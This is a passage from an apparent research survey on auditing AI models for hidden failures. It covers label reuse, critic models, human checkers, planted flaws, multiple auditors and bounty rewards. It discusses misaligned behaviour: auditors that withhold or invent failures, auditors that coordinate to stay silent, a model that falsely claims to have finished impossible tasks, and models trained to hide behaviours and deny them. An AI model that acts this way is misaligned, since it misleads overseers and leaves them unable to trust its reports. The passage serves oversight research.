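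We can't expect any efficient auditor to search a rich class of tests completely, so the guarantee covers only the tests that one auditor proposed, given its training, instructions and computing budget, and not all tests of the same size.

### Why reused labels mislead

Labels are expensive, so the overseer will want to use the same holdout set in every round. But the earlier formula for the number of labels assumes that nobody used those labels to choose the tests. The auditor learns something about the labels from each score it receives, and it can use that information in its next proposal.

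The resulting error can be large. Suppose the truth of each claim is a coin toss and the AI states 0.5 for all of them, so no test has any advantage. The holdout set has 10,000 labelled claims. The auditor submits 1,000 random rules for guessing which claims are true, and learns whether each rule was right more or less than half the time. It then reverses the rules that did worse and takes a majority vote of all 1,000.

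On the holdout set, this vote is right about 60% of the time. A test that accepts when the outcome agrees with the vote therefore seems to have an advantage of 0.1, well above the usual margin of error of about 0.01 for 10,000 labels. On fresh claims, the vote is right only half the time, so a developer who corrected the AI against this test would make its predictions worse.

The simplest remedy is to use fresh labels for every test. Globus-Harris and colleagues instead tell the auditor only whether the checker accepted each submission. In the example, all the random rules would fall far short of a threshold of, say, 0.05, so the auditor would receive 1,000 identical rejections and learn nothing about individual labels.

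Their proof counts the possible sequences of replies. If the auditor makes up to *U* submissions and the checker accepts at most $2/\varepsilon$ of them, there are at most $U^{2/\varepsilon}$ sequences. The auditor's choices depend on the holdout set only through these replies, so it is enough for the estimates to be accurate for every submission that could follow any sequence. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds if the number of labels is

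$$n \ge \frac{65\,\ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3} .$$

For 1,000 submissions, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 689 million labels. The same calculation gives about 3.4 million if the auditor fixes all its submissions in advance, and 3.4 billion if each submission gets fresh labels. For fewer than about 200 submissions, using fresh labels for each one requires fewer labels in total than the formula does. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding random noise to the checker's estimates would reduce their bound by a factor of $\sqrt{1/\varepsilon}$, which is 10 here.

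These figures apply when the checker measures improvements in loss. If it instead measures the advantage of submitted tests, each correction may lower the squared error by only about $\varepsilon^2$. The checker could then accept on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests, and the same argument requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ labels.

### Auditors that describe differences between texts

Language models can already propose tests for how two sets of texts differ and check those tests on held-out data. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a change. Both versions answer the same prompts, which are grouped by topic. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and writes a statement of how the versions differ. Another model then uses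 the statement to score which version probably wrote a single answer to a held-out prompt.

A statement passes if these scores separate the two versions better than chance would explain. Because the method tests many statements, Pope and colleagues apply a correction designed so that, on average, less than 5% of the statements that pass are false.

To check the method, they instructed one copy of a model to adopt each of 36 personas, with four runs per persona. In every run, at least one statement that passed described the planted persona, even though the prompts that produced it were about other traits. They then examined a model after editing ten facts in it. Its answers drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, which matched the subjects of some edits. A standard yes-or-no questionnaire had shown almost no change.

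The method also reported little when there was little to find. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 statements from persona prompts passed. About ten of 50 passed on prompts to complete texts about people and other named subjects, where the altered model was slightly less accurate and informative. Pope and colleagues warn that the method may miss rare failures, since it examines typical answers to a fixed set of prompts. A statement can also pass without being correct in every detail, because it only has to help tell the versions apart.

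A simpler test is whether two sets of texts differ at all. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025), a language model assigned held-out documents to the right group 86% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the group labels gave as large an improvement.

In these experiments, the label is the source of each text, which the researchers know without asking an expert. An auditor that looks for false claims needs labels for whether claims are true, so testing proposals takes much more work.

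### What generative adversarial networks show about the size of the class

Generative adversarial networks involve a similar contest between a model and its tests. A generator network produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. Training continues until the discriminator does no better than chance. Each setting of the discriminator's parameters defines a test, and all the possible settings together define the class of tests.

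*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that a moderate sample of real images is enough to evaluate every discriminator with $p$ parameters. With about $p/\varepsilon^2$ images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, each discriminator's average output on the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of its average on all real images.

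A generator that produced only those images would also pass. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes this result as a lack of diversity. For a discriminator with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a generator could pass by producing only about 100 million distinct images, however many kinds of image exist.

A much richer class catches this lack of variety but requires far more data. Arora and colleagues consider the class of all functions that change no faster than a fixed rate. When the data have many dimensions, this class can distinguish a simple bell-shaped distribution from any sample of realistic size drawn from it. Tests against the sample would therefore reject a perfect generator and accept one that memorised the sample. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes the same problem in training,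 where an overfitted discriminator guides the generator towards the samples in the dataset instead of the wider distribution.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) conclude in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* that the class of discriminators should be large enough to identify the true distribution but small enough to avoid memorising the sample. They show that even networks with one neuron can in principle tell any two distributions apart, though the measured difference may be tiny. Their bound on the amount of data needed depends on the discriminators, not the generator's size. An overseer who uses a stronger auditor may therefore need more labels, even if the AI under audit stays the same.

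Passing a large class of tests doesn't prove that the generator is right either. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) assume that a certain simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, and construct networks whose output is far from the target distribution even though no polynomial-size discriminator with a bounded rate of change can tell the two apart. More data and better training wouldn't help, because these networks already pass every such test.

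Experiments with language models show why the discriminator has to keep learning during training. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learned to imitate a teacher from the teacher's answers. When the discriminator was frozen, the student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator learned alongside the student.

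*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a discriminator to make a model's correct answers resemble human ones. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the model starts to learn from it, and afterwards it receives only answers that have passed a correctness check. It also trains on stored earlier answers, since a discriminator may otherwise stop detecting differences it once detected. Reusing earlier answers resembles Christiano's earlier advice to train the evaluator against all the AI's past strategies.

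### Invented failures and withheld ones

An overseer can confirm a reported failure without trusting the auditor that reported it. Suppose an auditor reports a test with an advantage of 0.1. By the earlier formula, 738 fresh labels are enough to estimate the advantage to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the test's size. With 1,000 such reports, about 2,100 fresh labels for each would keep the chance of accepting any invented failure below 5%.

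Corrections need more care because a dishonest auditor could report a real failure and supply a correction that lowers the average error but adds rare mistakes on cases it chooses. In the bounty scheme, the updated model runs the submitted *h* on every case in the group, and *h* can be arbitrarily complex. The overseer could accept the report as evidence but have a trusted developer write the correction.

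An overseer can't check in the same way whether an auditor is right to report no failure. The auditor may have found none, or it may have found one and withheld it. To tell which, the overseer would have to repeat the search they gave the auditor.

An auditor can also miss failures because it didn't search properly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. An auditor with this tendency might describe a thorough search it never carried out.

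Fresh labels protect against invented failures only if they are reliable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* mainly concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how far an experiment on one model bears on whether a later model is secretly pursuing its own goals. If an auditor objects to the answer, people may accept a bad objection or reject a good one. Later results correct such mistakes in most sciences, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error.

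### AI critics and the people who use them

Many critics report problems to a person, who decides whether they are real. In an early experiment, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Much of its training data came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs and recorded them. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

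McAleese and colleagues also applied the critic to ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and versions that reported more of these false bugs tended to catch more real ones. People working with a critic reported fewer false bugs than the critic alone.

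By late 2025, OpenAI was running an AI reviewer on all its internal code changes and on more than 100,000 external ones a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI chose to miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers tend to ignore a reviewer that raises too many. This makes the comments more useful, but it also makes a review without comments weaker evidence that the code is correct. The paper warns that teams may treat such a review as a guarantee.

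The reviewer and OpenAI's code-writing system are the same underlying model, trained for different tasks. The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code from that system. This is consistent with the two systems missing the same kinds of bugs, although one kind of code may also be harder to review. The comparison included only bugs that people had identified, so it can't measure how many bugs both the model and human reviewers miss.

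The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%, but people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied too much on the AI. The evidence alone also stopped helping as people gained practice.

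A broader study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. It used questions on knowledge, long documents and deception. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and sending low-confidence questions to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped on several tasks but not on any of the three deception datasets. An overseer who depends on an AI critic may therefore still miss errors where the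 critic is wrong.

### Planted flaws

To measure how much an auditor misses, an overseer can plant flaws and count how many the auditor reports. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

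With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied opening texts for the target to continue. Results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat access by more than 2.1 percentage points.

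These rates help an overseer decide how much to trust an audit that finds nothing. If 10% of models have a hidden behaviour and the auditor never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5% when the auditor detects 58% of such behaviours, but only to about 8% when it detects 22.2%.

Many runs failed because the investigator used the evidence poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal a clue without the investigator drawing the right conclusion, and that checking a hypothesis was easier than coming up with one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) avoids searching for prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour by briefly training a small number of the model's parameters on a fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this exposed hidden behaviours without knowledge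 of the trigger, but how well it compares with other auditing methods is still an open question.

Planted flaws can also measure how well human checkers perform. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught more of the things the AI had wrongly reported (51%) than of the things it had wrongly left out (40%).

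A detection rate for planted flaws applies to natural ones only if the two kinds are equally hard to find. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs differed from ChatGPT's natural errors. A dishonest auditor could also report every flaw that looks planted and withhold the rest. The overseer therefore needs planted flaws that the auditor can't distinguish from natural ones. Such flaws may become harder to make as auditors improve, since McAleese and colleagues found that larger models were better at telling whether someone had tampered with a piece of code.

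### Several auditors

A second auditor can report what the first one misses or withholds. As with human reviewers, adding auditors helps only to the extent that they don't all miss the same things.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All 11 together caught 93, considerably more than the best system alone, but their misses were far from independent. If they had been independent, multiplying the 11 miss rates gives the share of errors that should have escaped every system, about one in 6,500. Seven in 100 did.

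All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. In one case, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Running the same model three times didn't reveal additional errors, which suggests that copies of one auditor add little. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't identify an introduced error were correct.

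*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that dependence between results can be hard to detect. Results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated, and the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't may become unreliable at once. Ten clean audits that share such an assumption may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

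An overseer can vary the auditors' developers, training data and methods, and plant flaws to measure how often the auditors miss the same ones. These steps protect against deliberate silence only if at least one capable auditor is willing to report what it finds. Auditors that recognise each other's interests might all choose not to report the same failure.

### Rewards for confirmed failures

Paying auditors only for failures that fresh labels confirm gives them a reason to report what they find and little reason to invent failures. Globus-Harris and colleagues propose payments in proportion to $\mu\Delta$, the improvement in overall loss. The developer can limit total payments in advance because the loss can't fall below zero. At a rate of $1 million per unit of loss, payments for fixing a model with a loss of 0.2 would total at most about $200,000.

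This rule pays little for repairing rare failures, however serious they are. In the earlier example with 100 critical tasks among a million, repairing a complete failure on all 100 would earn $100. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the checker would reject the submission because the improvement is only 0.0001. An overseer could give critical cases more weight, but only if someone has identified them.

Rewards also work only if the auditor values them more than whatever it gains by staying silent. Competition gives an auditor more reason to report a failure, since another auditor may claim the reward, but this doesn't help if the auditors coordinate. If no reliable label can confirm a failure, the overseer can reward only objections that seem convincing. Training on those rewards would encourage persuasive criticism whether or not it was correct.
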